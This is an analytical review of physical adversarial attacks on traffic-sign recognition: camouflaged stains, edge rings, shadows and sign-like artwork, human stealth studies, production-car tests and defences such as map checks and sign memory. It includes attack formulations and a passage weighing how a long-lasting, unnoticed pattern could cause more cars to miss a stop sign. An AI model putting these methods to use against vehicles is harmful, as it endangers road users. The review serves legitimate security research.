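Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, generated stains, snow and discoloration on pictures of stop signs. Most attacks penalise the difference between the altered sign and a clean one. Duan and colleagues instead penalised the difference between the altered picture and a reference picture of, for example, a stain:

$$D_s=\sum_{l}\big\lVert G(F_l(x^s))-G(F_l(x'))\big\rVert_2^2$$

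Here $x'$ is the altered picture, $x^s$ is the reference, and $F_l$ is the set of features that layer $l$ of a neural network extracts from a picture. The Gram matrix $G$ records which features tend to occur together, wherever they are in the picture. Two pictures of rust can therefore count as similar even if the rusty patches are in different places. A strong change adds little to this penalty if it has the colours and texture of rust.

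In tests on 2,000 photographs, enlarging the stain raised the attack's success rate by up to 40%, while giving more weight to fooling the model raised it by up to 20%.

Duan and colleagues also asked 130 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, whether pictures were "natural and realistic" or "not natural or realistic". Each person judged about 15 pictures, shown one at a time in random order.

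| Attack | Judged natural and realistic |
|---|---|
| Bold adversarial patch | 19.0% |
| Faint pattern, at most 16 levels out of 255 | 77.3% |
| Camouflaged pattern | 80.7% |

The camouflaged pattern did about as well as the faint one. The 3.4-point difference could be chance, since each figure is uncertain by about 1.5 points.

These people judged digital pictures of bins, backpacks, cannons, jerseys and mailboxes, not road signs. All the pictures were altered, so it is unclear how often people would call an unaltered photograph natural.

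The faint pattern's high score is also weak evidence about printed attacks. When Duan and colleagues printed a pattern meant to make tree bark pass for a street sign, the faint method needed changes of up to 128 levels to succeed, and nobody rated the printed version.

The 32 people who rated computer-generated wear in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* looked at road signs, so their answers are more relevant here. But they rated how realistic the wear looked, and a realistic dent can still look deliberate.

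### Patterns along the rim

Because drivers usually look at the number, arrow or word in the middle of a sign, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confined their pattern in *The Outline of Deception* to a thin ring along the edge. The ring's width is 4% of the picture's shorter side, and the ring covers less than 10% of the pixels on average. It would probably look like a dirty or faded border.

The computer adjusts the ring to match the original picture in colour, texture and fineness of detail. It applies a colour penalty when the average colours differ by more than 12 on a scale where 1 is barely visible. Ji and colleagues cite a standard that classes differences between 10 and 49 as clearly noticeable, so the method allows a visible ring. Because the penalty compares averages, a ring that is too light in some places and too dark in others could also avoid it, although the texture terms discourage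 this.

A thin ring is also hard for a camera to record from far away. If a stop sign filled the picture, a ring of this width would be about 3 cm wide on a full-sized sign. In an image from the example camera used earlier, the ring would be between 4 and 5 pixels wide at 40 feet and less than one pixel wide at 200 feet.

Ji and colleagues printed their signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. The attack fooled the classifier it was designed for in 78.3% of the photographs, but it worked less often at greater distances. Widening the ring would help, but Ji and colleagues warn that too wide a ring covers the sign's content and becomes easy to notice.

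### Shadows and projected light

A shadow can change how a sign looks without anyone touching it. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a single triangular shadow and searched for the position that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the right answer. More complicated shapes could have fooled the classifier more often, but they would have looked less natural and been harder to produce.

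The simulation multiplies the lightness of every pixel in the triangle by a number $k$ and leaves the two colour values unchanged. In a collection of photographs of real shadows, the average $k$ was 0.43. The table shows how often shadows of different strengths fooled two classifiers in digital tests.

| $k$ | Classifier for US signs | Classifier for German signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (very dark) | 100% | 97.4% |
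| 0.43 (average) | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| 0.70 (faint) | 72.7% | 66.7% |

An average shadow is extremely visible, but people see such shadows on signs whenever the sun shines. On the 0-to-100 lightness scale used here, going from 50 to 21.5 reduces luminance by about 80%. The contrast between the light and dark areas is more than 200 times the threshold that Legge and Foley measured for stripes on a blank screen.

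The trade-off between strength and visibility matters less for shadows, because a shadow of ordinary darkness is already strong enough to work in most cases. A fainter shadow would work less often and might not look any less suspicious.

Zhong and colleagues also cast shadows on real signs and report that the shadows misled a moving camera over 95% of the time. But an attacker needs light from the right direction and an object in the right place, which *Adversarial Universal Stickers* notes may be hard on a cloudy day. The sun also moves, so a shadow that works at noon may have shifted or left the sign an hour later.

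*Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022), which proposes a defence, says that shadows were a concern in sign recognition long before anyone used them as attacks. Someone who sees a car misread a shaded sign would therefore have little reason to suspect an attacker.

Researchers disagree about how stealthy other light attacks are. Zhong and colleagues call laser beams and projected patterns conspicuous because they look artificial. Ji and colleagues consider light attacks better concealed because they are temporary and leave no trace, though they need costly equipment and suitable lighting. Both descriptions may be right, since a bright pattern is easy to notice while the projector is on but leaves nothing for someone inspecting the sign the next day to find.

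### Artwork that a machine reads as a sign

Ma and colleagues' method, DiffSign, does the opposite by producing pictures that a detector identifies as road signs but people do not. An attacker would not need to alter a real sign, and could instead put one of these pictures on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle, where it would look like a logo or street art.

DiffSign uses a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description. The description might begin with a stop sign but replace the word STOP with a ghost. The computer then adjusts the picture to minimise

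$$L=L_s+\lambda L_d$$

where $L_d$ falls as the detector becomes more confident that it sees the chosen sign, and $L_s$ falls as the picture gets closer to the unusual part of the description, such as the ghost. A separate model that compares pictures with text calculates $L_s$. When Ma and colleagues removed this term, the attack still fooled the detector, but the pictures often contained a readable STOP.

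The 121 people in the study mentioned earlier judged ordinary signs, DiffSign's pictures and pictures from older attacks. The questions were "Do you think there is a real [Sign Type] in this image?" and "Do you think this image is likely to appear in daily life?"

| Image | Contains a real sign | Likely to appear in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 90% | – |
| Rival method, without the word STOP | 26% | 18% |
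| Rival method, with the word STOP | 68% | 63% |
| Older pixel pattern imitating a stop sign | 21% | 12% |
| Older pixel pattern imitating a speed-limit sign | – | 14% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

The rival method also generates pictures from text. According to *MAGIC* (2024), it removes features such as shape, colour, text or pattern from the description of a normal sign.

DiffSign succeeds when people answer no to the first question and yes to the second. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign from a car but not from drivers needs a yes to both. By that standard, the rival pictures containing the word STOP did best, with 68% yes on the first question and 63% on the second, although Ma and colleagues count the 68% as a failure. But those pictures don't hide anything, since they are also meant to be detected as stop signs.

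The second question avoids asking directly about attacks because that could make people suspicious. But people might also say no because a panda painted on an octagon is unusual, even if they suspect nothing. Ma and colleagues do not report answers for ordinary signs or real street art, so it is hard to say whether 41% is low.

They also asked 100 other people to identify stop signs in pictures whose descriptions left out one feature, or all of them.

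| Feature removed | People who saw a stop sign | Pictures the detector took for a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All four | 16% | 54% |

Removing the text affected people the most and the detector the least. This fits the researchers' view that people recognise a sign mainly by its text. Each row covers only three pictures, though, so the smaller differences may reflect those particular pictures. Recognition was below 40% even when the text was supposed to remain, so the word alone was not enough to make a sign reliably recognisable.

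### Ratings of cars, umbrellas and picture frames

The most thorough rating study used simulated cars. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made 2,688 pictures of cars that were unaltered, ordinarily painted or covered in one of five adversarial designs. They recruited 126 people, with an average age of 22, on a university campus. Each person rated the naturalness of 320 pictures from 1 to 5, after looking at each one for 2.5 seconds while a camera tracked their eyes.

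Unaltered cars received an average naturalness rating of 3.93, and the most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77. Cars looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light. People gave lower ratings when their gaze stayed on the car, which fits the idea that natural-looking patterns don't hold attention.

The method from Duan and colleagues scored lower for naturalness overall than another attack, but higher when the car was 10 metres away or seen from certain angles. A team that shows people only one view could therefore find either method more natural, depending on the view.

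Naturalness ratings may also depend on who runs the test. In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), 106 people scored car designs from 1 to 10, and 60.4% reportedly considered the paper's own design natural, against 43.4% for the rival MeshAdv. Li and colleagues tested five designs, including these two, and MeshAdv scored as the most natural. The two studies used different pictures and scales, so both rankings may be right, but a team's test of its own method is weak evidence that the method looks more natural in general.

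*FlyTrap* (2025) tested an attack in conditions closer to how people see things in public. The attack is a patterned umbrella that interferes with cameras programmed to follow a person. The researchers showed 200 people a video of someone holding the umbrella in a crowd on a day that was not sunny. They first asked what people had noticed and then asked about suspicion. The order matters because a question about suspicious objects makes people search their memory for one. Sixty-five people (32.5%) noticed the person with the umbrella, and 19 (9.5%) paid special attention to that person.

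*SteeringFrames* (2026) directly tested how suspicious people find picture frames with patterns that influence AI models that read images and text. Fifteen volunteers answered 20 questions each, choosing the more suspicious of two pictures. They chose the adversarial frame over an ordinary one 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 77%. The researchers acknowledge that their frames may look slightly more suspicious than ordinary ones.

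*SCOOTER* (2025) offers a more careful procedure for measuring noticeability alone. Participants rate on a five-point scale how sure they are that a picture has been modified. They see a mix of real and altered pictures, so researchers can measure how often they wrongly suspect a real one. Six extra items identify participants who aren't paying attention. The procedure is for digital images, but researchers could use it with photographs of printed signs.

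The table shows which of the three judgements about a sign each study comes closest to measuring.

| Study | What people judged | Closest judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Whether altered pictures of objects looked natural | Noticeable and suspicious, combined |
| Ma and colleagues, first question | Whether a picture contained a real sign | Recognisable |
| Ma and colleagues, second question | Whether a picture was likely in daily life | Suspicious, indirectly |
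| Li and colleagues | How natural simulated cars looked | Noticeable and suspicious, combined |
| *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* | How natural car designs looked | Noticeable and suspicious, combined |
| *FlyTrap* | What stood out in a video | Noticeable, then suspicious |
| *SteeringFrames* | Which of two pictures was more suspicious | Suspicious |
| *SCOOTER* | Whether a picture had been modified | Noticeable |

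Asking people whether a sign looks "natural" is a poor way to test imitation graffiti. A person may call a sign covered in graffiti unnatural because it has been altered, or natural because such signs are common. The attack depends on people dismissing the marks they notice, so researchers need to ask separately whether people notice the marks and whether they find them suspicious.

### Similarity scores in place of human answers

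Li and colleagues surveyed 48 physical attacks, 20 of which were claimed to be natural or stealthy. Eleven of the 20 papers making that claim reported no experiment to support it, and only five included tests with people.

Ji and colleagues judge their edge patches by image-similarity scores. On SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures, their ring scored 0.929 and a small square patch scored 0.959. Yet participants in Duan and colleagues' study called examples from the same kind of attack as the square patch natural only 19% of the time. The square patch scores well, however gaudy it is, because it changes only about 3.5% of the picture.

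The shadow attack's similarity score was only 0.818, and its average change per pixel was three times the ring's. A shadow lowers the score a lot because it changes a large area, even though people see shadows all the time.

Li and colleagues compared several scores with their human ratings. SSIM had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the ratings, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pictures in the same order. LPIPS, the learned perceptual distance described earlier, had a correlation of only 0.11. They advise against using either to measure the naturalness of physical attacks, but consider SSIM the best substitute if their own trained scoring model isn't available.

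That model reached 0.75 on the simulated cars but only 0.43 on 504 real photographs. It learned from ratings of cars, so without new human ratings there is little reason to trust it on stop signs.

### From a screen to a road

A picture on a screen gives people a better look at a sign than they would have from a car. In Li and colleagues' study, people sat about 70 cm from a 16-inch screen. A stop sign that filled a third of the screen's width would look as large as a real one about 15 feet away. A car at 30 mph covers 110 feet in 2.5 seconds, so its driver couldn't see a sign at that size for that long. Drivers also have to watch traffic and haven't been asked to rate the sign.

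Screen tests therefore probably overestimate how many drivers would notice a pattern on a single trip. But people who pass the same sign every day could notice an overnight change that would look normal to a stranger, and a pedestrian waiting at the junction has plenty of time to look. Tests that use still pictures can't reproduce either situation.

Among these studies, only Li and colleagues compared surroundings. They placed their cars against two simulated backgrounds and found that the background had no significant effect on naturalness (p = 0.588). This does not settle whether a tree behind a perturbed sign helps to hide it, because participants did not have to search for the car and two backgrounds are too few to represent the range of places where signs stand.

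Surroundings could still affect suspicion in ways this study did not test. Graffiti on a stop sign may seem ordinary beside a painted underpass but odd on a country road where the other signs are clean. A triangular shadow makes sense on a sunny day near a post or branch, but not under an overcast sky. To test this, researchers could show people the same altered sign in places where its marks fit and in places where they don't, then ask what they noticed without first mentioning tampering.

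## Whether it matters that people notice, and what happens on real cars

Disguising an adversarial pattern as graffiti or wear is worthwhile only if the attacker loses something when people notice the pattern. For stop signs, Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the attacker loses much.

### The knocked-over stop sign

They consider someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at an intersection. Making a subtle adversarial sign takes effort and expertise, and it may not work on the car's model. The same person could cover the real sign with a picture of another one, put a bag over it or knock it over. A sign lying on the ground defeats the detector in any light, from any angle and at any image size, whereas printed patterns often fail when these change.

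They also argue that designers have to make a self-driving car safe when it doesn't detect a stop sign, whether or not anyone attacks signs, because signs blow over in the wind, some intersections lack a sign they should have, and detectors miss some ordinary signs. If designers manage that, a printed pattern adds little danger.

The first half is hard to dispute. The second half describes what a safe car should do, though this is difficult. A car can watch for crossing traffic at every intersection, but it can't stop at every one, so it needs some evidence of who has to give way.

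*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who pulls in front of Waymo's driverless taxis, hems them in with traffic cones and throws eggs at them. He needs no machine learning and makes no effort to hide. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because he had caused no damage. Someone who wanted to cause a crash, rather than just stop the cars, would risk a far more serious prosecution and have more reason to avoid notice.

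### What an attacker gains by going unnoticed

Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. They say only that they could not find a real system where an attacker needed an undetectable change.

Lasting longer can matter more than working well. If $r$ vulnerable cars pass the sign each day, the attack hides it from a share $s$ of them, and it stays up for $T$ days, the number of cars that miss the sign is

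$$N=r\,s\,T$$

Suppose 200 such cars pass each day. A knocked-over sign affects all of them, but a crew puts it back after one day, so $N$ is 200. A graffiti-like pattern that works on only 10% of cars but stays up for 60 days affects 1,200. The pattern therefore suits an attacker who doesn't care which car crashes or when, but removing the sign would work better for someone waiting for one particular car.

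How long a mark stays on a sign depends partly on whether anyone reports it. Somebody will probably report a missing stop sign because it endangers every driver, but people have less reason to report graffiti on a sign they can still read. According to Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (2026), many cities learn about potholes from residents' reports and manual inspections, which give them incomplete information. If cities learn about altered signs in the same way, marks on a readable sign could stay there for a long time.

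If someone discovers one altered sign, the attacker can also lose the use of others. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who has examples of an attack can use them to train a better model. A manufacturer with one printed pattern could do this and update all its cars.

It is less clear that the effect on a human driver helps the attacker. In a car that only assists its driver, a driver who reads the stop sign can brake when the car doesn't. A knocked-over sign warns neither the driver nor the car, but a pattern that people overlook leaves the sign readable to the driver, so the danger comes from drivers who have stopped paying attention. Noticing the pattern wouldn't help much unless the driver knew what it was for, since a driver who dismisses it as graffiti is no better prepared than one who doesn't see it.

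If the sign looks ordinary, someone reviewing the video after a crash will probably blame a software fault, and nobody will look for an attacker.

### With nobody in the car watching the road

Many cars now have no driver who might notice an altered sign. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was deploying driverless cars in 15 US cities. The fleet had 4,488 vehicles by the end of November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

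When a car has no human driver, an attacker doesn't need to hide the pattern from one. But there is also nobody to brake, so a pattern that defeats the car's own safeguards is more dangerous than it would be in a supervised car, even if it is easy to see.

Remote operators help some driverless cars when they get stuck. Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* describes remote staff who help decide where a Waymo car goes next, and quotes a Tesla executive who told lawmakers that Tesla relies on similar operators. But failing to detect a stop sign wouldn't trigger a request for help, so a remote operator would probably never look at the sign.

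Ma and colleagues argue that inspectors can easily spot patches and stickers on existing signs during routine inspections. This is plausible for bold stickers, if inspectors come often and remove whatever they find. A pattern that looks like fading might survive an inspection, because a crew may leave a slightly faded sign up for another year.

Waymo's cars now report potholes to cities in a pilot programme, and they could also report every place where the map shows a stop sign but the detector finds none. These reports would depend on the detector's failure rather than on how the sign looks to people, so an attack that worked on more cars would produce more reports. The sign's appearance would matter only when a person reviewed the report. A reviewer who saw an ordinary-looking sign might attribute the miss to chance and leave the sign in place.

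### One sign reader on a test track

All of this assumes that printed patterns work on real cars. Morgulis and colleagues tested this in 2019 on the sign-recognition system of one production car. They had no access to its model, so they designed speed-limit signs to fool their own classifiers, using grey patterns they hoped would look like wear.

The researchers showed about 1,500 designs on a television screen, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away and ran a different classifier on the photographs. About 100 designs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it read the clean sign correctly. They picked the final signs from these by hand, printed them at full size and set them up around a track in the Negev desert. They then drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h while recording the system's output from the car's internal network.

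About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The researchers had already discarded most of their designs, so the 40% rate does not apply to adversarial signs in general. They had at first expected fewer than 5% to work on the car.

The figure also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Some signs made the system freeze for about a minute, and the researchers counted this as a success. They counted no reaction as a failure, because ignoring an adversarial sign is a reasonable way to deal with it. But if the sign were a stop sign, no reaction would be what the attacker wanted.

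### Thirty tests on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They used four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks, including RP2, and computed each against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for stop signs and six for 25 mph signs, all meant to hide the sign from detection. They drove each car past each pattern three times on the roof of a parking structure.

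| Car and function | Patterns that hid the sign | Car keeps a detected sign in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop signs | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop signs | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limits | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limits | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limits | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The patterns worked on all three runs in two of the 30 combinations and failed on all three in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models that the attacks weren't designed for. All four cars recognised the ordinary signs every time.

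Three runs are too few to show whether a pattern always works or only usually does. A pattern that worked on only 37% of runs would still succeed in all three about one time in 20. The low overall rate is better supported because it comes from five functions, with six patterns for each.

This result contradicts the 40% from the Negev less than it seems to, because the two teams tested different attacks. Morgulis and colleagues screened 1,500 designs and tried to make the car misread a number, while Wang and colleagues used a few patterns from earlier work and tried to make the car show nothing.

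### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues think the low success rate may be partly due to a feature they call spatial memorization. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed.

Researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 responded every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps track of a lost object for no more than three seconds.

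To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could store it. The researchers turn this into a system-level success rate for hiding attacks:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from which the model can detect an ordinary sign, which is divided into $n$ equal stretches, and $f_i$ is the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the attack hides the sign. The car travels at speed $v$ and needs to detect the sign for a time $t$ to store it, so it has $d/(vt)$ chances to store the sign over the whole distance. The exponent is the number of chances in each stretch.

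Suppose the car can detect the sign from 30 metres, travels at 10 metres per second and needs one second for each attempt at detection. It has three chances, one in each 10-metre stretch. If the attack hides the sign in 100%, 90% and 20% of frames in the three stretches, the usual average success rate is 70%, but the system-level rate is 1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. If the attack fails in every frame of any one stretch, the system-level rate is zero.

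The researchers applied the formula to printed stop signs and the models each attack was designed for. RP2's success rate fell from 56.8% of frames to 6.6%. The success rate of the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* fell less, from 87.1% to 45.1%.

Memory can't fully explain the results on the four cars. Car 1 had no such memory and still resisted every pattern, while car 2 had it and missed two of the altered stop signs. Some patterns may not carry over to the models in these cars.

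The researchers also drove at only 5 mph for safety, which gave the cars more time to detect the signs. If a car can detect a sign from 40 metres and needs one second to store it, it has about 18 chances at 5 mph but only three at 30 mph. By the formula, an attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames throughout the approach would succeed 15% of the time at 5 mph and 73% at 30 mph. The formula exaggerates the difference because it treats the chances as independent, but the patterns might well have succeeded more often at ordinary speeds.

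If a car remembers the signs it detects, a fake sign only has to fool it once, while an attack that hides a real sign has to work every time. With five detection attempts and a 50% chance of fooling the car at each, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the fake sign succeeds 97% of the time. Ma and colleagues later tested their sign-like artwork on two production cars, which displayed a sign that wasn't there in 97% of runs.

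### A sign lost against one stretch of surroundings

The background behind a sign can change as a car approaches. Suppose a camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, the centre of a stop sign is at 2.5 metres, and a hedge 4 metres high stands 30 metres behind the sign. From more than 20 metres away, the centre of the sign appears against the hedge. From closer up, the line of sight is steeper and passes over the hedge, so the centre of the sign appears against the sky.

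If a pattern hides the sign only against leaves, a car with sign memory detects and stores the sign once it gets within 20 metres. The system-level rate is then zero, so the attack has failed by this measure. But a car travelling at 30 mph would have to brake firmly, at about 4.5 m/s², to stop in 20 metres. At 40 mph it would need about 8 m/s², close to the limit of good tyres on a dry road. The formula gives late and early detections the same value, even though the difference matters greatly for a stop sign.

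The order in which backgrounds appear behind the sign therefore matters. If the sign first appears against the sky, perhaps because the road comes over a crest, the car stores it, and no harm is done if the car then fails to detect it against the trees. If the trees come first, the car may not detect the sign until it is too late for storing it to help.

As a rough illustration, the table uses the 2017 drive-by counts to show how often Faster R-CNN missed the darker version of the extreme sign, the type that stood in front of the tree. The last column assumes one chance to store the sign at each distance.

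| Surroundings | Far | Medium | Near | Average | System-level success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 100% | 71% | 27% | 66% | 19% |
| Sky | 48% | 77% | 4% | 43% | 1% |

Memory of earlier detections would have defeated most of the attack in both settings, mainly because the model detected the sign at close range. If those detections come too late for a normal stop, so that only the far and medium distances count, the attack's success rates rise to 71% against trees and 37% against the sky. These figures come from very few recordings and a model without memory, and some of the misses against the sky would have happened without the pattern. Even so, they suggest that a tree behind the sign matters most early in the approach.

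### The position in late 2026

In their survey of attacks, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) consider the sensors' input the most exposed part of a car's vision system. An attacker can make patches and printed signs cheaply, with no access to the model. Gupta and Passerone also write that adversarial signs "can easily deceive" a vehicle's sign classification. The tests on production cars support the claim about exposure much better than the claim about easy deception, since a cheap attack may still fail on 28 of 30 attempts.

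Gupta and Passerone also complain that results are hard to compare because studies use such different models, data and measures. They want common tests that measure how performance declines as conditions worsen and record outcomes such as collisions and emergency braking. Such tests would distinguish a sign that a car detects at 40 metres from one it detects at 10.

Neither test on production cars involved a driverless taxi. The survey lists 13 cameras, four lidar units (which measure distance with laser pulses) and six radars on Waymo's latest system, whereas Tesla's has cameras and no lidar. A printed pattern doesn't change a stop sign's octagonal outline, so lidar might still detect it.

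The sign failures that made news in 2026 involved no adversarial patterns. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. In November, Waymo recalled its whole fleet because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. California had already barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide, as Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. These incidents show that cars still lack some of the safe behaviour Gilmer and colleagues considered necessary, but not how well the detectors worked, because a car can detect a sign and still not act on it.

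### Map checks and altered signs

Some defences make it less important whether anyone notices a pattern. Waymo (2020) explains that its maps record stop signs, so its car can determine that a vehicle on a side road has to stop. If the car also uses the map for stop signs on its own road, hiding or knocking over a mapped sign achieves little.

The result depends on what the car does when the map and the camera disagree. *HD Live Map Part 3*, by the mapping company HERE, gives priority to the car's object detection. That is sensible when the camera detects an obstacle that isn't on the map, but it would be wrong when the camera misses a stop sign that is. Stopping whenever either source indicates a stop sign would be safer, although the car would sometimes stop where a city had removed the sign, and it would still stop for a fake one. A car that ignored every sign that isn't on the map would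 ignore fakes, but it would also ignore new and temporary signs.

Ordinary cars may have no such check. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that any brand they tested uses anything but the camera to recognise signs. Maps can't explain the failed attacks either, because no map would include signs put up temporarily on a roof.

Another defence is to compare a sign's face with a clean one and flag large differences. Attackers need a strong pattern, which makes the change easier to spot, since it is easy to measure that a stop sign has lost half its red. If the detector finds nothing, the car can use its map to work out where to look. Most of the flagged signs would have ordinary graffiti or dirt on them, so the response has to be minor, such as stopping anyway and asking the city to clean the sign. The car then doesn't have to judge whether the marks are deliberate, so disguising them as vandalism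 no longer helps the attacker.

Sign memory makes the defender's task even easier. Wang and colleagues point out that a defence against hiding attacks needs to restore detection at only one moment when the car could store the sign. A check that works only while the sign is against open sky would be enough, as long as the car still has room to stop when it reaches that part of the road.
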